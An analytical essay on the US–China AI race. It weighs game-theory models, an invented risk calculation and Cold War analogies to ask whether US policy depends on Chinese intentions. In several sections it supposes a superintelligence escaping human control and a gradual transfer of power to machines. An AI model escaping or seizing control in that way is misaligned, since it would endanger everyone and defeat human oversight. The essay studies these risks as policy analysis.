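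CSET's list of donors for 2025 does not include Open Philanthropy. Google's charitable arm gave at least $1 million, and Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple gave less, and Nvidia gave under $15,000, too little to buy much influence. Still, these donors have a more direct commercial interest in policy towards China than a foundation does.

Employment may affect the debate more than grants do. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a hostile article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Anthropic advertised in spring 2026 for "geopolitical analysts" to brief the government on AI competition. Ding expected Anthropic's paper to provoke more argument than it did. He thinks many of the people best able to criticise it, including former Biden officials, now work for the company or hope to.

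### Concordia AI's position in Beijing

Concordia AI depends on the tolerance of Chinese officials. GovAI's profile *Brian Tse* lists the Concordia founder's advisory role at the state-backed World AI Conference and positions on expert bodies of a Chinese industry alliance and a national science association. These connections help Concordia find documents and bring people together, but it could lose them if it embarrassed the government.

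Concordia AI does publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026 it reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its *World AI Conference Recap* called the implementation of China's global action plan for AI governance "unclear". But criticizing models and vague plans is safer than criticizing the leadership. Readers can check Concordia's translations and test results against the originals, but its overall judgements of how seriously Beijing takes AI risk warrant more caution.

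### Suspicion and closed archives

People who work across both countries face other obstacles besides security clearances. 80,000 Hours notes that since 2020 Britain has required security vetting for Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI. The United States restricts trade with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutions most active in international safety work, so a job there could limit someone's later work with American partners. In 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country.

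Even specialists who avoid these problems have less to work with than their predecessors did. In City Journal's *Parsing China*, a translator of Party documents says that foreigners cannot enter most Chinese archives, officials no longer give interviews, and visas are hard to get. Researchers have gone back to studying speeches and regulations, as they did when the field began.

### Other regions

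Few of these programmes cover any country besides China. CSET plans to do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries in the coming year, but its stated priorities include nothing comparable on India or the Gulf states. Yet Singer pointed out in 2024 that other countries can fill the gaps when Washington restricts trade or investment, and that some are financial centres through which money could reach China. The chip controls of November 2026 also cover data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. To predict whether such rules will work, an analyst has to know what governments in places like the Gulf want from Washington and Beijing, and training in Chinese politics teaches little about that.

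## Whether conclusions about racing hold whatever China intends

Some people think expertise on China settles even less than the dispute between Ding and Anthropic suggests, because China's intentions make no difference to what America should do. If they are right, specialists could correct every mistake about Beijing's plans without changing the decision. Three arguments of this kind favour racing, and one counts against it:

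1. China's leaders can hide their intentions or change them, so America must plan for what China is able to do.
2. Racing is America's best reply whether or not China races.
3. Chinese companies will follow close behind American ones to make money, whatever Beijing wants.
4. Superintelligence that nobody controls is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so racing is a mistake under any Chinese intention.

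In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count a country as racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI first, so by their definition a country can build a great deal of AI without racing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Dario Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

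### Planning for what China could do

Governments often plan for what a rival could do, because a leader can change a policy much faster than anyone can build an industry. That reasoning is partly persuasive in China's case, because Chinese policy-making is opaque and Chinese companies became much more open about wanting AGI in little more than a year. Even if the Chinese government is only curious about AGI in 2026, it could be determined to build it by 2028.

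But this only shows that America should prepare, and racing is one of several ways to prepare. A government that fears a sudden Chinese push could also watch for large new data centres, protect American models from theft and defend its networks better. If Chinese planners also looked only at capabilities, they would see America's lead in computing power and conclude that China should already be racing. Most specialists think China's government is not racing, so at least one of the two governments does not seem to plan this way.

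Hidden intentions also matter less if the project is hard to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that building superintelligence would take data centres so large that foreign governments could spot them from outside. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add evidence. The paper draws on research into why arms control is rare, which found that inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying without learning its other secrets. This is easiest when the forbidden technology looks different from civilian technology and is not integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general meets neither condition but that a superintelligence project would meet both.

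Katzke and Futerman may be too hopeful about the first condition, since satellite images could not show whether a cluster like Zhipu's was serving customers or training a new model. They concede that control would become harder if developers learned to train such systems with less hardware or across many sites. Still, their argument does not require perfect inspections, because if both countries would much rather hold back together than race, each can accept some doubt about whether the other is doing so.

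### When racing is the best reply

Game theorists call a choice dominant if it is best whatever the other player does. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players both do worse because each follows its own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the view of people who favour racing. Each cell gives America's payoff first and China's second. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

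| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. America should therefore race in both cases, so it doesn't need to know China's plans. China reasons the same way, so both countries race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

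The second table shows the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think are closer to the truth. These payoffs form a stag hunt, a game named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now America gets 5 by holding back and 3 by racing if China holds back, so it should hold back too. If China races, America still does better by racing. America's best choice depends on what it expects China to do, and evidence about China becomes valuable again. (How sure America would need to be depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.)

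Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three payoffs between the first table and the second. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They say that racing is then no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still as good as holding back if China holds back, and better if China races, so a cautious government would still race. The result changes only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they expect cooperation to bring joint safety research and a lower risk of war. They do not estimate how likely that cooperation is.

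They could have drawn a further conclusion from their doubts about domination. If the loser of a race could still defend itself, holding back alone would be worth more than 0. If it were worth 2, and there were no bonus for cooperation, America would do at least as well by holding back as by racing, whatever China did.

Katzke and Futerman also describe the contest as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. (The payoffs in their table fit that description only if the column player's number comes first.) But they give an example in which a selfish government would still race. In it, America expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate America. A government that thinks domination is as bad as extinction will go ahead. Someone who cares about humanity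 as a whole might not, since people can recover from domination. Even in this example, the case for racing depends on an estimate about China, because the same government would hold back if the 20 per cent were 5 per cent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out which game applies under different conditions. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits of a safe win, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. They find four possible situations:

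| Situation | What the two states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both see catastrophe as far worse than losing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to pause |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing more than catastrophe, especially when they are almost level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is confident of winning anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

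Beliefs about China's intentions matter most in the Trust situation, because it is the only one with two stable outcomes. In Safe Harmony, a state pauses even if its rival races. Under the formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest reach Safe Harmony when a catastrophe is roughly nine times as bad as a safe win is good, assuming little technical uncertainty. A government that took extinction seriously might well judge a catastrophe to be that bad.

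The model is odd in that a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" is closer to careful development than to a ban. America's lead is also hard to measure in the model's terms, because the gap combines computing power, research and the size of the economy. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would move the world towards a joint pause. Their evidence is mostly Western surveys, open letters and government actions from 2023 and 2024, and the current American administration has since spoken against strong rules. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), also finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes risks that build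 up over time.

Racing is the best response to whatever China does only if the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. China's intentions also affect those payoffs, because losing to a China that would use superintelligence to rule other countries would be much more dangerous than losing to one that would use it to sell robots.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Sheehan told Thompson that the dilemma is real but that a decisive strategic advantage is doubtful, though the two claims often go together. He contrasted his view with that of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who he said believes that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave it permanently subservient. If Sheehan is right, each country is still tempted to race, but the loser survives and can catch up. America would have much less reason to accept a serious risk of losing control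 of AI for a few months' lead.

The main argument for a decisive advantage is that automated AI research would let the leader's advantage keep growing. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also makes this argument. Katzke and Futerman add two conditions. Military power must increase suddenly, since rivals could copy a slow improvement or interfere with it. The new systems must also be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, or the loser could still threaten to destroy cities.

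Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but it may have no such power over one at level 29. They give several reasons to expect rivals to stay close:

- Catching up may be cheaper than leading, partly because a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs.
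- Spies can steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of security, they put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only the top level would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state.
- A country that fears domination might sabotage the leader's data centres or even attack them.
- Military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories cannot produce as quickly as software improves.

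An intelligence explosion could take a country through fifteen levels before its rivals managed one or two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if that happened, no country would have the advantage. This makes a decisive advantage less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a country might get through an intelligence explosion and remain in control of its systems.

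James Fearon set out his doubts about a decisive advantage in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses would have been hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence could find every missile submarine. The strongest evidence on that would come from people who know about submarines, missile defence and AI research. China specialists can say more about how Beijing would react if it believed America was about to gain a decisive advantage.

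### Companies that follow for commercial reasons

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to stay close behind American ones, as Chorzempa's description of them as fast followers suggests. They can sell a model that is nearly as good for less money, and this can happen even if nobody in Beijing wants AGI.

But it is a poor reason for America to race. If Chinese companies stay about four months behind however fast the Americans go, racing brings both countries to superintelligence sooner and leaves America's lead unchanged. If they depend on American models for much of their progress, as the slipstream theory suggests, an American slowdown would slow them too. The argument for racing is stronger if they could continue at full speed alone, because they would then pass a paused American laboratory within months. Which of these is true depends on their chips, researchers and data, and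 hardly on anyone's intentions.

"Whatever Beijing wants" is also too strong. The Chinese state has forced popular apps off the market, and it could cut off a data centre's electricity. Companies will probably keep following as long as the government allows it, so the premise describes what happens without an agreement. Whether companies would obey an agreement depends on whether Beijing wanted to enforce it.

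### A danger that does not depend on the builder

If people lose control of a superintelligence, they will be in danger no matter which country built it. Rendall and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper, list loss of control as the third of three dangers of a race. The other two, losing to a rival and starting a war, are familiar from earlier arms races.

Their discussion of war is more cautious than many warnings about it. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side could enter a crisis expecting to win. A country might also attack to stop its rival from pulling ahead. But the three writers see reasons to doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many politicians regard as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and that an AI race would make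 any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who race because the prize is so large should also expect unusually large risks from losing control. A system that could defeat every army on earth would be an enormous threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain that advantage before rivals caught up, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it.

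They use similar reasoning about war. America could race without a serious risk of attack in only three cases:

- Its rivals have not understood what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and America has no reason to hurry.
- America can hide how close it is. But the data centres would be very hard to conceal.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

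This is a strong reply to anyone certain that a lead would be decisive. It is weaker against someone who thinks a lead would be useful but not decisive, since rivals would then have less reason to attack.

Racing also leaves safety researchers less time at every stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. They also list four routes to catastrophe that could remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted: misuse by those owners, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical alignment work alone would not solve these problems. Laws, treaties and public debate would also have to change, and they cannot speed up as easily as software.

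The shared danger is a reason not to race whatever China intends, but it does not always outweigh the reasons to race. An American race adds risk in either case, and only if China is racing might it also make Chinese domination less likely. Developers also differ in how likely they are to lose control. Chinese companies publish few safety tests, which could be taken as evidence that an American superintelligence would be safer. That might be true if the American companies were careful, but racing would make them less careful.

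No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share ways of preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share AI alignment methods in the same way. But some of these methods also make models more useful, so governments would have to choose carefully what to share.

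### The best case for racing

The strongest case for racing starts from the premise that loss of control is a real danger. If China is certain to build superintelligence as fast as it can, most of that danger exists whatever America does. Racing would then add a little to the danger but greatly reduce the chance that China will dominate America. America might also build a lead large enough to let it slow down at the most dangerous moment, as Aschenbrenner recommended. Its safety researchers could study the most advanced models and use them as assistants. If all went well, people would get new medicines and greater wealth sooner.

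Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make much of this case themselves. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, but they argue that nobody can be that certain and that America's own behaviour affects what China does. They also note that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival, so racing could be a mistake even if the rival were certain to race.

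Using a lead to slow down is the most attractive part of the case, because it offers an answer to loss of control. But America would have to give up part of its lead just when the lead seems most valuable. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while America built a system that could overthrow the Chinese government, and they warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

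Despite these replies, racing could still be the best of several bad choices for a government that cared mainly about its own survival, if China were certain to race, a lead were decisive and America could probably keep control. But whether China is certain to race depends on its intentions, so supporters of racing need evidence about those intentions to make their best case, though they had hoped to do without it.

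### Keeping options open

RAND's 2026 strategy is a plan for a government that does not know which of these situations it is in. According to a summary by Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now so that America can still choose later. The money would go to AI safety research, ways to see how much computing power other countries are using, technology for verifying compliance with agreements, reform of the security services, and emergency planning.

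RAND compares seven more definite strategies, which include American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global halt and almost unrestricted acceleration. It says the right choice depends on five unknowns:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth the benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can live together stably
- whether countries can agree to restrain development
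- whether one country can gain a decisive advantage
- whether export controls and similar measures can stop a rival's programme

Only the possibility of restraint depends heavily on what China's leaders want. The other four depend mostly on technology, although China's determination would affect how hard its programme was to stop. Understanding China's leaders better would therefore help with one important part of the decision but leave most of the rest uncertain.

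*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a similar position. It recommends that America concentrate on avoiding disaster instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This would include making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces.

Both plans are sensible under uncertainty, but if American companies keep developing AI at full speed while the government builds its inspection tools, the chance to pause could disappear before the tools are ready. Clark, whose own company builds one of the most advanced AI systems, thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

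Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose deterrence instead. Under their plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would respond to what a country builds, so the plan seems not to depend on that country's intentions. But it works only if each government believes its rivals see the danger and would act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms could eventually remove the need for large data centres, and that if cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

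### Which conclusions depend on Chinese intentions

China's intentions can mean whether it would race, whether it would keep to a limit, or what it would do with a lead. In the table, a conclusion depends on these intentions if new evidence about any of them could reverse it.

| Common conclusion | Does it depend on Chinese intentions? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| America must race because China is racing | Yes | Whether a lead is decisive, and how likely America is to lose control |
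| America should race whatever China does | Partly, because they affect how bad it would be to lose | Whether the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma |
| A Chinese lead would be a disaster | Yes | How large the lead is and how much power it gives |
| Both countries could agree to slow down | Yes | American willingness, and whether each can check on the other |
| America could safely pause alone | Partly | How far ahead it is, and how much Chinese companies rely on its models |
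| Chinese companies will stay close behind | Only if Beijing might restrain them | Chips, talent and access to American models |
| A small lead would let one country dominate | No | How fast AI improves, and whether it can defeat nuclear forces |
| Racing makes loss of control more likely | No | How much time safety research needs |
| American companies should protect their models from theft | No | The cost, since other governments and criminals may also try to steal them |
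| Countries should share some safety research | No | Whether the research also makes models more powerful |

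## How an error about China changes the result

A conclusion can depend only slightly on China's intentions. If an analyst thinks China is almost certain to race when the true chance is only moderate, the best American policy may be the same either way. The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt cannot show how large an error has to be before it matters, because their numbers only rank the outcomes. To find that out, the analyst has to judge how bad each outcome would be.

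### An invented calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented only to show how the reasoning works. Losing control of AI counts as a loss of 100, and D is America's loss if China dominates it. Each cell gives America's average loss.

| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **America races** | 20 + 0.1D | 20 |
| **America slows** | 20 + 0.5D | 5 |

The 20 is the percentage chance of losing control if either country races, and the 5 is the chance if neither does. When China races, it has a 10 per cent chance of dominating America if America also races, and a 50 per cent chance if America slows.

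Now let q be the chance that China races even if America slows, and suppose for the moment that America's choice has no effect on China's. America's expected losses are:

- if it races, 20 + 0.1qD
- if it slows, q(20 + 0.5D) + 5(1 − q)

Racing is better when the first number is smaller, which happens when q is greater than 15 ÷ (15 + 0.4D). In the last column of the next table, America's choice is no longer assumed to have no effect. Instead, an American race makes China certain to race, so the loss from racing is 20 + 0.1D.

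| How bad Chinese domination would be | Race only if q exceeds | Same, if American racing provokes China |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as losing control (D = 100) | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Half as bad (D = 50) | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| A tenth as bad (D = 10) | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Suppose one adviser puts q at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.6. If D is 50, the first should recommend slowing and the second racing, so it matters who is right. If D is 100 and there is no provocation, both should recommend racing, so their disagreement about China's plans doesn't affect the recommendation. If D is 100 and there is provocation, the first adviser should switch to slowing.

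Most of the public argument is about q, but D matters at least as much. Lowering D from 100 to 10 reverses the answer for anyone whose q is between 0.27 and 0.79, which probably includes most people who are unsure.

Which of the two possible mistakes is worse depends on D. If D is 100 and q is really 0.2, racing by mistake is 4 points worse than slowing. If q is really 0.8, slowing by mistake is 29 points worse than racing. A government with these fears therefore has good reason to err towards racing. If D is 10, racing by mistake is about 11 points worse than slowing, and slowing by mistake is about 0.2 points worse than racing, so the government should err towards slowing. Advice to "play it safe" about China is therefore of no use until the adviser says how bad Chinese domination would be.

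### When China's plans stop mattering

Some changes to the assumptions make q irrelevant. If slowing does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control, the 5 becomes a 20, and racing is at least as good as slowing for every value of q. Someone who thinks alignment research will not benefit from extra time should hold this view. (Provocation brings q back even then, because racing could turn a peaceful China into a competitor. Racing would be better only if q were above 0.2.)

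The opposite happens if a slower America is no easier to dominate. In that case 0.5D becomes 0.1D, and slowing is better unless China is certain to race, in which case racing and slowing are equally good. This is roughly the position of people who think a lead in AI would never be decisive.

The first table also favours racing in one respect, because it uses the same chance of loss of control whether one country races or two. If a race between two countries raised that chance to 30 per cent, the threshold for D = 100 would rise only to 0.33. But for D = 10 there would be no threshold, and America should slow even if China were certain to race.

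### Races that fulfil themselves

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues think that a China that is not racing may feel compelled to start if the story of an AI race takes hold. The initially false belief that China is racing would then become true.

The error would also be very hard to recognise, because q is the chance that China races even if America slows, and once America has raced, nobody can observe what China would have done otherwise. Americans would see China racing and conclude that they had been right.

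So far, there is better evidence that American chip controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency than that they have provoked a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has also repeatedly loosened the controls, which doesn't look like consistent racing. Beijing has therefore received mixed signals.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which better information about a rival usually makes a race more dangerous.

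Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working well and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays much the same role as D in the calculation above.

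The percentages in the next table are the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
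| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, at least when it has only one rival. A team that knows it is weak takes that risk, because it is unlikely to win any other way. When every team knows where all the teams stand, the leader drops just enough precautions to keep the second team from trying to overtake it, so it is careful only if it is far ahead. Public rankings of American and Chinese AI models provide this kind of information. Judging by the race model, even accurate news of a narrow gap could be harmful.

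But this does not show that Americans would be better off knowing less about China's intentions, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing and knows how hostile the others are. Teams can be unsure only about capability. In the calculation with q, America does not know whether it has a competitor, and finding out is valuable. If D is 100 and q is 0.5, the better choice is to race, with an expected loss of 25. If America could find out beforehand what China would do, it would race only when necessary, and its expected loss would fall to 17.5.

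Knowing the other side's intentions could still sometimes do harm. If China learned of an American plan to slow down, it might see a chance to overtake, and either government might discover that the other was more hostile than it had thought. The model's strongest lesson for policy is probably the effect of enmity on risk. Halving enmity cuts the risk by almost half when two teams know something about their capabilities, so exaggerating the other side's hostility is itself dangerous.

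### The German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the Allies feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They had good reasons, according to HistoryNet. They knew that German scientists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. And when Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one type of reactor, the Germans quickly repaired it.

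The American government sent a team called Alsos to Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, two physicists in Italy told the team that a German bomb would probably take at least ten years, but this was only an informed guess, since neither had worked on one. The team found better evidence in November 1944, when it reached the university at Strasbourg and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit went through the papers of German scientists there. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

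The American project continued after the discovery at Strasbourg. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States tested its first bomb in July, and in August, nine months after the discovery, it dropped two on Japan. By then the United States had another enemy to use the bomb against, and the people in charge had other reasons to finish it.

The original decision to race is easier to defend. A Nazi victory would have been a very large D, and the Allies saw no danger in their own bomb comparable to losing control of a superintelligence. Even a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify the project, so a more accurate estimate of that chance in 1942 might not have changed the decision. People who use the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI need to explain why the danger from America's own system would be equally small this time.

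### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The table shows how American estimates changed. Its figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate.

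| When | Whose estimate | Date it applied to | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | All agencies | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 200 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| September 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 50 |

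Even the estimate of 10 to 25 turned out to be slightly high.

The analysts were right that the Soviets could build a working ICBM, and their mistake was largely about what Soviet leaders had decided to do with it. Those leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design. The analysts expected Moscow to deploy quickly because they thought such missiles were so valuable to Soviet strategy, and Khrushchev encouraged this view by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun. When the analysts found no firm evidence of large deployments, they reasoned that the missiles might still be there, since American spy planes had seen so little of the country. An analyst who assumes that Beijing must be racing because AGI would be so valuable makes the same kind of inference.

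Self-interest probably made the error worse. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force and gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The low estimates were closer to the truth, but the Army and Navy had very little evidence for them either.

Two new sources led the agencies to correct the mistake. Bird and Bird write that the first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies cut their estimate that September, almost four years after the forecast of 500.

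Better evidence also improved their forecasts. In September 1961 they expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number in operation on 1 October 1963 at 105 to 120.

### What Washington did about it

After Sputnik, the US government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cites later studies which found that Kennedy had chosen to believe the Air Force's numbers.

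Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told an interviewer decades later that it took him three or four weeks in office to discover that the gap was in America's favour. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls about 6,000 American strategic warheads against about 300 Soviet ones. He also remembers the CIA as having been right, but its numbers had been much too high as well. In February 1961, when McNamara says he reached his conclusion, the CIA's Sherman Kent admitted in a draft briefing note that nobody knew precisely how many ICBMs the Soviets had. McNamara may have been sure of the overall balance before anyone could be sure about missiles, because the overall balance included bombers.

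The correction exposed Khrushchev's bluff during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and Bird and Bird say it gave the government a new basis for planning what to buy. But it did not stop the build-up. In December 1962, more than a year after the agencies had abandoned the idea of a missile gap, McNamara advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 launchers for land-based Minuteman missiles and 656 for submarine-based Polaris missiles (McNamara, *Mutual Deterrence*, 1967).

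McNamara's reason for doubling was that the estimates were uncertain and having too few weapons would be intolerable. That argument applies almost as well to a weak rival as to a strong one. In 1967 he said he did not think the Soviets were trying to gain the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because America would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever they did. A false belief had helped to start the programmes, but by the time experts corrected it, the government no longer relied on it to justify them.

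### An error in the other direction

Americans exaggerated the Soviet Union's strength during the missile gap, then underestimated it in the mid-1960s. A 1965 intelligence estimate projected 514 to 582 operational Soviet ICBM launchers for the 1968 fiscal year. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised this to between 600 and 700. A Pentagon summary held by the National Security Archive then forecast 660 to 1,000 land-based missiles by 1971.

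McNamara had been saying that America's advantage of three or four to one would last for the foreseeable future. *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a newspaper report of the time, describes how he came to claim only that America would keep a "substantial" lead. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM launchers around 1970.

This mistake did less damage than it might have, because America already had many more weapons than it needed to retaliate. A country with a lead of a few months in AI would have much less protection from a similar error. People who still applied the lesson of 1961 in 1966 could have been badly wrong. In the same way, specialists who correctly said in 2024 that Beijing was not racing to AGI may no longer be right in 2028.

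### Whether America provoked the Soviet build-up

The Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s could be an example of a self-fulfilling race. America overestimated the Soviet programme, built a huge force in response, and then faced a large Soviet force. McNamara came to believe something like this, and said in a 1967 speech that a build-up on either side necessarily triggers a reaction on the other, "whatever be their intentions, whatever be our intentions".

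Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, disagreed. He said the Soviets built up when America did, but also that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up". In the calculation's terms, Brown thought q was close to 1, while McNamara thought America had provoked much of the Soviet effort.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) sides with Brown. It accepts that the two countries' programmes affected each other but says the United States was never the "lead cause" of an arms race. It also objects that McNamara's theory assumes other governments only react and have no ideas of their own about their security. That criticism is fair, and China specialists often make a similar complaint about American writing on Beijing. But provocation can matter in the calculation without being the main cause, as long as America's choice sometimes tips a hesitant rival into racing.

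The timing partly supports both sides. The Soviets began urgent work on their second generation of missiles around 1958, before the American build-up, and American analysts in 1961 believed that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers. So the Soviets would probably have built a large force anyway. It is harder to say whether they would have built more than a thousand, because most of those missiles came after the American ones.
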